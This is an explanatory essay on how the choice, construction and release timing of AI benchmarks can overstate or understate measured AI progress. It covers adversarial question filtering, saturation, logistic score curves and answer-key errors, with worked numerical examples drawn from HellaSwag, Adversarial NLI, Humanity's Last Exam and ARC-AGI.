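# Do benchmark selection effects overstate or understate AI progress?

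## What does it mean for the choice of tests to overstate or understate progress?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be chemistry questions, competition mathematics, software bugs to fix, or puzzles with no obvious use. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Nobody can measure a model's ability directly, so most charts of AI progress plot benchmark scores, or some quantity computed from them, against model release dates.

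People choose the tests behind those charts with current models in mind. Developers learn very little from a test that every model passes or every model fails, so there isn't much reason to build one. A selection effect here is a distortion that arises when people's choice of tests depends on how models perform on them. It could make progress look faster, slower, or steadier than it is, depending largely on the stage of a benchmark's life at which people make the choice.

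### Where choice enters a benchmark's life

*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, divides a benchmark's life, from the builder's point of view, into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Two other things happen between release and retirement that the builder doesn't control. Companies decide which scores to report, and models improve until they score near the maximum.

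When designing a benchmark, builders choose an ability to test and tasks to represent it. Many also try candidate tasks on existing models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, object that builders often keep the tasks that are hard for current models compared with humans, a practice usually called adversarial construction. Their examples are HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Builders also choose when, or whether, to release a benchmark, and a team that finds every model scoring 95% on its draft may well never publish it.

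Developers then pick the results they want to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers named when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they counted, 63.2% were named by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of American school competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had built. Readers of these announcements therefore see a different selection each time, and each company can feature the tests on which its model gained most. It is harder to tell how far companies use that freedom, because the data cover only one year and omit benchmarks that companies ran but did not name.

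Organisations that track AI progress also choose which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Whether a benchmark is unsaturated depends directly on how well current models do on it.

The last step is to retire a test once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. *BetterBench* recommends that builders phase out or replace a test at that point. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that builders plan for this when they create the test, and that bodies such as government AI authorities and industry consortia enforce the decision. Companies also seem to retire tests less formally, by no longer quoting them. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in the 2025 announcements, 71.9%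 had come out within the last three years. Some older tests are still used, such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge from 2020, which was among the ten most popular.

### How capability turns into a score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the link between a model's ability and its score with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the bracket is zero and the score is 50%, so D is the capability at which a model should get half the test right. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises around that point. It is large when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can soon do most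 of them, and small when their difficulty varies widely.

Take a test with α = 4 and D = 2, and five models whose capabilities are half a unit apart:

| Capability C | α(C − D) | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1.5 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2.0 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2.5 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 3.0 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

The models improve by the same amount at each step, but their scores rise by different amounts, so someone who saw only the scores might report a breakthrough in the middle and a slowdown at the end. The numbers are roughly realistic. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 is at 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97 and o3 at 2.51, and the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) rose by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, scores on a test with α = 4 go from 10% to 90% in two years,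 and scores on a test with α = 2 take four. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The flat ends of the curve are the test's floor and ceiling, the lowest and highest possible scores. The test can't distinguish between two models that are both at its floor or both at its ceiling. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is a much better model. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. One model can be near the ceiling of one test and the floor of another. In Epoch's data, the original GPT-4 gets 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock competition paper.

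A test's floor can be above 0% and its ceiling below 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling. Baack and colleagues cite a review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam.

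*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, older ones more so. Its saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the test can't reliably distinguish the top five models. To keep very large tests from dominating, the paper calculates the error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. On a 400-question test, the index is 0.95 if the top five models score between 90% and 92%, and 0.19 if they score between 40% and 60%.

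Without that discount, the 0.95 in the example drops to 0.38, which moves the test from the top of the study's five bands to the middle one. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, the ranking of the 60 tests stayed much the same, but only about a fifth of the tests stayed in the same band. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the "nearly half" figure. The index also doesn't account for how far the top scores are from 100%. A test on which all the best models are stuck at 30% can count as highly saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and a new kind of model may raise scores again.

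### Scores have no natural unit

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues that most calculations on benchmark scores mean little because the scores have no natural unit. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the score is the fraction completed. The benchmark's designers choose how many tasks of each kind to include, which determines how much a given improvement in ability raises the score. If most of the tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement around that level can raise the score a lot. Such scores can still rank models loosely or show that a model has reached some milestone, but on her account they can't show that progress has sped up or that AI is halfway to some goal.

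Her example is FrontierMath, which she treats as 300 problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means a model has solved 60 more of them. The model may have improved at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have been similar and the model learned the one skill they all needed. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the problems to find out which happened.

Vaintrob doubts that these distortions cancel out across a large number of tests, partly because of a selection effect. When existing tests can't separate models of similar ability, there is more pressure to find tests that can. If released models come in clusters, new tests will then concentrate around the ability levels of those clusters, and a scale that pools the tests would exaggerate small differences between similar models. This is a guess that she has no data for, and she warns that she has no real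 background in benchmarking or statistics. It does fit the incentives of people who build tests, though.

Two measures are meant to improve on raw scores. One is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced at the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

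The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures model capability on a single scale. Epoch AI fits it jointly to scores from many benchmarks, using the equation above. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Vaintrob is less worried about the time horizon, since minutes are at least a real quantity, but Gregory Lewis (2026) does not find that enough. In *General capability*, he writes that the debate needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter", and he thinks no existing measure provides it. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes are taken literally as capability, that one version update was a bigger advance than everything in AI up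 to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale the same step is about 1.3 doublings, which sounds more sensible, but using that scale is itself a choice. The time horizon also has a ceiling. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Level, speed and change in speed

The complaint that tests overstate progress can refer to how capable models are, to how fast they improve, or to whether that speed is itself changing. A bias can affect one of these and leave another alone. In this invented example, true capability rises by 10 points every year, and the other rows show what three different faults in the tests would do to the chart:

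| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Speed on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 10 a year |
| Every reading 8 points too high | 108 | 118 | 128 | 138 | 148 | 10 a year |
| Every gain stretched by half | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 15 a year |
| Gains stretched by half after year 2 only | 100 | 110 | 120 | 135 | 150 | 10, then 15 |

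If every reading is off by the same amount, the measured speed is still correct. A constant stretch exaggerates the speed but doesn't create a false acceleration. For example, if the tests multiply every gain by 1.5 and true progress doubles from 10 points a year to 20, the chart goes from 15 to 30, which is also a doubling. This is why Epoch can call the absolute slope of the ECI meaningless and still read a change in slope as faster or slower progress. That inference holds only while the stretch stays constant. In the last row the stretch changes, so the chart shows an acceleration that never happened. A changing stretch can also hide a real acceleration. If true progress sped up to 15 points a year after year 2, but the tests of that period shrank every gain by a third, the chart would show a steady 10 throughout.

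If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI models relative to the time people need, every model's time horizon comes out too long, but the trend hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of their trend more than any single time horizon. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, so the length of a time horizon depends heavily on whose working time is measured.

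The choice of tests can also distort the measured speed of progress. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR suggests one possible explanation, which is that the time estimates for SWE-bench are too low, especially for the easier tasks. Weaker models would then get horizons that are too short while stronger models get roughly the right ones, making progress look faster than it is.

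### Overstated relative to what?

A bias needs a true value to depart from, and there are at least three candidates.

The cleanest standard is a fixed population of tasks, such as all the repair jobs that came up in a set of software projects last year. One could measure the bias by comparing how fast models improve on a random sample of those jobs with how fast they improve on a test made only of jobs that models had failed. But a test that is accurate for one population may be very inaccurate for another, because model performance varies enormously between them. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

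Most people care about useful work, which is harder to sample. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its researchers saw performance drop substantially when they judged the work as a whole. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions polling in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Tidy tests therefore probably overstate how well AI can do real jobs, but they don't necessarily overstate how fast it is improving. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

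The third candidate is a latent general ability, the C in the equation. Scores on very different benchmarks rise together, which makes an index like the ECI possible, but Epoch AI leaves open why they do. There may be a common factor behind them, something like IQ in humans. Or companies may work on each domain separately and make sure that every release improves on all of them. If there is a common factor, a biased choice of tests leads to an error in estimating it. Otherwise the index is only an average over whichever tests somebody included, with no deeper quantity to misestimate. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't capture everything. Several Claude models, for example, beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more coding tests would presumably rank those models higher.

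### Two opposing hypotheses

On one view, benchmark selection exaggerates progress. Benchmark builders choose tasks that current models fail, which is where the next models have the most room to improve. Benchmarks are released when scores are about to rise, and companies advertise the ones on which scores rose most. This would make measured progress faster than progress on a fixed population of tasks. If the effect also grew stronger at some point, progress would appear to accelerate when it hadn't. Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when the ECI and the time horizon both appeared to speed up, and that the two agree because they share a flaw.

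The opposing view is that selection hides progress, especially acceleration, which could look like steady improvement in the scores. Test builders aim a little beyond the best current models. When models improve faster, builders make harder tests that span a wider range of ability, so scores keep rising at the same pace. Any gains models make after reaching a test's ceiling go unrecorded, because by then people have moved on to another test.

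The choice of tests could overstate and understate progress at the same time. The overstatement mainly affects the speed of progress and the understatement mainly affects its acceleration, so the same chart could show AI improving faster than it really is but speeding up less than it really is.

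## Does building a test from questions that models fail exaggerate later gains?

Adversarial construction, in which builders keep the questions that existing models get wrong, is an easy way to make a test that current models can't pass. The models used to select the questions, called reference models, are bound to do badly on the finished test. Later models may do better even if they are no more capable, because builders didn't pick the questions those models get wrong.

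The method became popular because ordinary tests often contained giveaways. In SWAG, a 2018 test of everyday common sense, a model reads a description of an event and picks the most likely continuation from four. People scored 88% and the best early models scored below 60%, but a new language model called BERT then reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, showed BERT only the four endings, without the description, and it still scored 75%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60%, although random guessing would score 25%. A program had written the wrong endings, and BERT had largely learned to recognise that program's style. Throwing out questions that a model answers easily is a quick way to remove such giveaways without having to identify them.

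### How builders select for failure

Some builders automate the search for questions that models fail. To make HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, Zellers and colleagues took the openings of video captions and how-to articles and had OpenAI's first GPT model write many wrong endings for each. A filter then repeatedly split the questions at random, trained the larger version of BERT on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested it on the other 20%. Each time, the filter replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily, until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. People then checked the questions and replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic. On the final 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and no model tested reached 50%.

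*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) filtered whole questions. Each question asks which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to. Paid workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. The reference model was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The researchers trained it briefly on 6,000 of the valid questions, then used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of those lists and discarded a question if at least 75% of the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right. They repeated this, removing up to 500 questions at a time, until too few qualified, which left 12,282. This filter is gentler than HellaSwag's because it removes only questions that simple classifiers can answer from RoBERTa's numbers. On the remaining questions, the best model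 scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

Other test builders have people write questions against a live model. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. A worker received a passage and one of those three labels, wrote a statement to match, and immediately saw the model's prediction. The worker kept writing until the model was wrong or the worker reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. A question could enter the test only if other people confirmed its label.

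The reference model changed with each round. The first round used BERT. The second used several copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points and partly on first-round questions, and the software picked one at random for each turn. The third used a wider range of passages and stronger copies that had also trained on second-round questions. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform where new rounds could continue indefinitely. The platform started with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

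*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected its questions from experts instead of paid crowd workers. It offered a $500,000 prize pool and received questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Before submission, each question was tested on several leading models. It went on to expert review if the models couldn't answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. After two rounds of expert review, the public set had 2,500 questions. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

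### Failing by chance and failing differently

A model may fail a question because it lacks the ability to answer it or because of bad luck, since most current models give somewhat different answers each time. A test built from failed questions includes both kinds, but if the same model tries again, it will tend to get some of the unlucky ones right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When results depend partly on chance and people select the extreme ones, the next results tend to be less extreme.

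Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate questions. The reference model always solves 6,000 of them, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 2,000, and never solves the last 2,000. The builder runs the model once on each question and keeps the questions it fails.

| Type of question | Candidates | Kept | Reference model solves on a second run | A different, equally able model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
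| Reference model always solves | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model solves half the time | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Reference model never solves | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 (17%) | 1,000 (33%) |

The reference model scored 0% on the 3,000 remaining questions because only questions it got wrong were kept. On a second run, the same model scores 17% without having improved.

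The different model in the last column can solve 500 questions that the reference model never solves, but it fails 500 that the reference model always solves, so both average 70% on the full set of candidates. The test includes the first 500 but leaves out the second, because the reference model doesn't fail them. As a result, the different model scores 33% on the test.

Suppose a third model can do everything the reference model can and also solves 500 of the "never" questions. This model is actually better, scoring 75% on the full set. On the filtered test it also scores 33%, so that score can't distinguish real improvement from a different pattern of mistakes. The filtered test also makes the real improvement look larger, because the extra 500 questions are 5% of the candidates but 17% of the test. That may not matter to readers who care only about hard questions, but it exaggerates progress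 on the builder's original set of tasks by a factor of more than three.

The size of the rebound depends on how many questions the reference model sometimes gets right. If p is its chance of solving a given question, its expected score on a second run is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E means the average over all the candidates. In the example that is 0.05/0.30, or 17%. If the model either always or never solved each question, the rebound would be zero. If every question were a coin flip, it would be 50%.

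Builders can shrink the rebound by requiring repeated failures. If the reference model has to fail each question three times, 2,250 questions remain, and it scores only about 6% on them when tested again. The requirement has much less effect on the different model, which still scores 28%, because most of its advantage comes from questions that the reference model never solves. Using several dissimilar reference models should reduce that advantage more, provided that future models make mistakes similar to theirs.

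### The effect on real tests

Adversarial NLI comes close to running this example as an experiment. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two ordinary question sets, SNLI and MNLI, and then evaluated both models on all of the paper's test sets.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (not adversarial) | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points |
| MNLI (not adversarial) | 86.7% | 90.8% | 4.1 points |
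| Round 1 (written against BERT) | 0.0% | 47.6% | 47.6 points |
| Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | 28.9% | 25.4% | −3.5 points |
| Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) | 28.8% | 22.1% | −6.7 points |

RoBERTa would look like an enormous advance from the first round alone, but a step back from the third. The reference models in the later rounds were copies of RoBERTa with more training than the one in the table. The RoBERTa in the table still did worse than BERT, which was the weaker model on both ordinary tests.

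A model like BERT gives the same answer every time, so chance plays no part in its zero here. The 47.6-point jump must therefore combine real improvement with a different pattern of mistakes. RoBERTa makes about 31% fewer errors than BERT on MNLI and about 15% fewer on SNLI. If it had fixed that share of BERT's errors on the first round and made no new ones, it should have scored between 15% and 31%. The remaining 17 to 33 points would come from mistakes that the two models don't share. This suggests that roughly a third to two thirds of the jump was spurious, but the estimate is loose because the first round has longer passages than the ordinary tests and workers wrote its questions to be tricky.

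HellaSwag offers some evidence against a large effect. Although BERT-Large had filtered the questions, it still scored highest, at 47.3%. The original GPT scored 41.7%, and a model built on ELMo, an older system, fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3%. A clear lead in ability can evidently outweigh the disadvantage of having been the filter, but that disadvantage was still considerable. Zellers and colleagues made another version of the how-to questions using BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, as the filter. BERT-Large scored 63% on that version, but about 41% on how-to questions it had filtered itself, before people checked them. Changing only the filter therefore moved its score by more than 20 points.

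Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did the most systematic study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted WinoGrande's filter and applied it to four existing tests, two of natural language inference and two of common sense. They filtered each test with 18 different models in turn, producing 18 versions of it, and scored all 18 models on every version. They trained separate copies of each model for filtering and scoring.

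Stronger reference models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference model, no model scored above 45%, and random guessing scores about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed from one version of the test to the next, sometimes drastically. Models built from the same pretrained model as the reference model dropped several places, except those already near the bottom, and none of them rose.

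Some of the changes in rank must be noise. After the strongest filtering of the two inference tests, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could change a model's rank, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. But noise doesn't explain the drops well, because it should have moved some of the lower-ranked models up. The models in the study were small by current standards, at 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and most could only classify text. The exact numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to a modern exam, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

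### Can scores on such a test mean anything?

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting current models' failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the reference model, or just by making different ones. Researchers could even do this deliberately, for example by avoiding the reference model's training data so that their model makes different errors.

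They also object that filtering removes whatever the reference model already does well. If a reading test should cover negation, arithmetic and pronouns, and the reference model has mastered pronouns, the filtered test may contain almost no pronouns. A new model could then be terrible at them with little effect on its score. Filtering caused a related problem in *WinoGrande*. The original Winograd questions came in pairs, with a small change of wording that flipped the answer, so a model couldn't do well on both by relying on word associations. The filter often removed one question of a pair and kept the other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the surviving questions have no partner, and that many no longer meet the original criteria. The same paper regards a later system's score of 91.2% on WinoGrande as showing little progress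 in common sense.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that adversarial tests make models look worse than they are. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. People often disagree about the right label for a sentence, so even a perfect annotator will sometimes be in the minority and would score 0% on a test made only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of capability. He found papers that cited results from Adversarial NLI as proof that language models ignore negation, without telling readers how workers had chosen the test's questions.

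This complaint is about understated ability, but the same low starting point makes later progress look fast to anyone who takes the 0% at face value. Bowman leaves open whether adversarial tests can compare models, which Phang and colleagues examined. Bowman also co-wrote that study and the paper with Dahl, so the three criticisms aren't independent.

Kiela and colleagues discuss several of these objections in defence of their platform. They accept that the questions may depend too heavily on the reference model, and suggest using many models with different architectures. They also recommend testing on every round and on good conventional tests, so that a model can't gain by forgetting what earlier rounds covered. They concede that no builder can filter questions with a model that doesn't exist yet, but they hope that today's models, taken together, are good enough for the questions they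 all miss to be hard in general.

The results from Adversarial NLI partly support them. In rounds 2 and 3, which used several copies of RoBERTa, BERT also did slightly worse than random guessing, so the workers had found weaknesses that both models shared. But using a wider range of reference models also puts more models at a disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues tested their 18 models on those two rounds, most performed at chance, and only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, clearly did better. A varied group of reference models may therefore only delay the false part of the gain until a new type of model arrives.

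Builders can use human opponents more fairly by measuring how often people fool each new model when they are trying to fool that model, and both camps seem open to this. Every model then faces questions aimed at it, so no model benefits from being new. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, about 18% of the workers' attempts produced a confirmed error by BERT, and in the second, about 8% produced one by RoBERTa. Bowman and Dahl likewise see a place for competitions that compare how hard it is to find errors in different systems. The drawback is that people have to write new questions for every model.

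The builders of Humanity's Last Exam gave their own warning about early gains. When Phan and colleagues ran models on the finished exam, the scores were low but not zero:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | 13.4% |

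They attribute the non-zero scores to noise, because models sometimes guess right and sometimes do worse than random guessing on multiple choice. They kept the questions that models sometimes guess right instead of filtering more strictly, and caution that small movements near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

A larger exam wouldn't fix this. With 2,500 questions, the sampling error on a score of 3% is about a third of a percentage point, so a rise from 3% to 5% would easily pass a standard significance test. That result would show that the two models differ on these questions, but not that they would differ on questions chosen some other way.

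### Wrong answers in the key

Selecting questions that models fail can also make progress look slower than it is. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. The filter tends to remove such questions only when the reference models make the same mistake as the answer key.

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 candidates in the earlier example had wrong official answers, and the reference model never solved any of them. They would make up 3% of the candidates but 10% of the finished test. Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter filter, which about 13,000 questions passed from 70,000 attempts. If 5% of those attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions that passed. This figure illustrates the effect and is not an estimate, because some attempts may have been revisions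 of the same question and experts later reviewed the questions that passed.

There is good evidence that questions models fail are more likely to be mislabeled. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the worker's label on 29.7% of attempts. Disagreements in which other people confirmed the worker's label made up only 18.3% of attempts, so about 38% of the model's apparent errors were unconfirmed. In the second and third rounds, which used better models, about half were unconfirmed. The share of doubtful labels rose as real errors became rarer, so the problem should get worse as models improve unless test builders check labels more carefully.

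Automatic filters caused similar problems. Human accuracy on HellaSwag's video captions was only 60% before people checked the questions, because the filter had favoured "wrong" endings that were plausible. Several rounds of checking raised it to 94%. For the two inference tests in their study, Phang and colleagues had the labels that five people had originally given each question. When they filtered with stronger reference models, the remaining questions were ones on which those people had agreed less. Some of these questions may be truly hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

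FutureHouse estimated that the literature contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. If all of those answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 71% on the questions FutureHouse examined. The errors would also shrink gains, since a model that solves another 10% of the valid questions would gain only about 7 points. The estimate doesn't apply to the whole exam, which emphasizes mathematics, and a contradiction in the literature doesn't always mean that the exam is wrong. Phan and colleagues held a public review after release for people to report faulty questions. Correcting the answer key can itself raise scores, so a trend that spans a correction is reliable only if someone rescores the old models with the new key.

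### Why the false gain comes early

The spurious part of a rise in scores is limited to questions that the reference models failed by bad luck or for reasons peculiar to them. New models can gain those points only once, so further gains have to come from questions that are hard for both old and new models.

The bad luck disappears when someone reruns the reference models, which happened before publication for Humanity's Last Exam. Its launch scores come from new runs on the finished exam, so a chart that starts from them excludes most of the rebound, while one that assumed a starting score of 0% would include it.

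Most of the gain from making different mistakes appears with the first strong models that the builders didn't use as a filter. Comparisons between two later models are much fairer because neither influenced the questions. The gain can be delayed because models related to the reference models share part of their disadvantage. Phang and colleagues found this shared disadvantage even between separately trained copies that had only their original pretraining in common. A company whose models served as the filter may therefore appear to lag until it changes its methods, while competitors with less similar models appear to leap ahead.

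Results on older language tests suggest that the false gain can be 15 to 30 points when the questions were selected using a single reference model or a closely related family. The false gain is probably smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, where several leading models had to fail a question for it to be included, although no study has measured it there. It matters less when scores have risen further. A false gain of 5 points could account for most of an increase from 3% to 10%, but only about a ninth of an increase from 5% to 50%. Large increases on these tests therefore mostly reflect real improvement on the questions the builders kept, though the same improvement would look smaller on the full set of candidate questions. The simplest precaution is to measure progress only among models that weren't used to choose the questions.

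## Do tests fall quickly because progress is fast, or because of how and when they were released?

Fast progress is only one possible reason for scores on a test to rise from near zero to near-perfect within a year. Adversarial construction can produce part of the rise. Models also reach near-perfect scores sooner if the tasks are all about equally hard, or if the test is released just as models are starting to solve them.

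### How long a test lasts when progress is steady

The equation that links capability to scores, score = σ(α(C − D)), also shows how long a test should last. Solving it for the part in the outer bracket gives

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

At a score of 10% the right-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.197, and at 90% it is ln 9, or about 2.197. The left-hand side has to rise by 4.39 in between, which takes 4.39/α units of capability. If capability grows by v units a year, then

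time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (αv) years

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a test with a slope of 4 saturates in two years, and a test with a slope of 8 in one year. These slopes are illustrative, but Epoch AI also expects tests with steep curves to saturate quickly. A test may therefore saturate quickly only because it covered a narrow range of difficulty.

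The formula contains α and v only as a product. Scores rise at the same rate on a test with a slope of 8 when progress is 0.55 units a year as on a test with a slope of 4 when progress is 1.1 units a year. Nobody can distinguish these cases by looking at one test's scores, however many models take the test.

### When the clock starts

People usually count a test's life from its launch, when the best score could be almost anything. If the launch score is s, the wait for 90% is (2.197 − ln(s/(1 − s)))/(αv) years. For a test with a slope of 4 and progress of 0.55 units a year, that gives:

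| Best score at launch | Best score a year later | Time from launch to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 3.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 2.3 years |
| 33% | 82% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 97% | 0.4 years |

Capability grows at the same speed in every row, but in the first year the score rises 4 points in one row and 49 in another.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in November 2019, shows how much a test's release date can affect how quickly it seems to fall. Chollet later wrote that language models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Seven months after GPT-4o came out, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, using an enormous amount of computation. The test had lasted more than five years after its release. If Chollet had published it in May 2024 instead, scores would have risen from 5% to 87.5% in seven months, and people would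 probably cite it as one of the fastest falls on record.

Builders have good reasons to release a test only when models are close to making progress on it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that builders don't sample at random from all possible questions in a field, and that the questions that separate leading models are near the current frontier. Models would score zero for years on a test far beyond the frontier, so few people would bother to write one. Most charts therefore leave out the years when scores would have stayed near zero, and tend to begin shortly before scores rise.

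Some builders release tests even later than that. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, introduced 544 simple prompts on which the top five models already scored 96% to 98% in a single attempt. To get a useful spread, they kept the same prompts but changed the scoring rule, requiring models to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. This brought the top five models' average down to 85.8%. Most of that drop follows from the rule itself, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time would pass four independent attempts in a row about 89% of the time.

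### Why near-zero scores are hard to extrapolate

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) compared scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen found scores moderately predictable but especially hard to forecast on the flat start of a test's curve, before they began to rise steeply.

The formula shows why. Suppose the best model scores 1%. A score of 50% is about two years away if the test has a slope of 4, and about one year away if the slope is 8. After a year, the scores would be 8% and 45%, but the two tests can't be told apart from the 1% score alone. Ho and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because nearly all the scores it has for them come from the flat part of the curve. Anyone who relies on such an estimate will be surprised by how early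 the test falls, even if capability is growing exactly on trend.

ARC-AGI-3 followed this course in 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. When it launched in March, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists the next scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He noted that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. His extrapolation looks reasonable so far, but he made it after scores had started rising, and the spring scores alone would have been consistent with almost any forecast.

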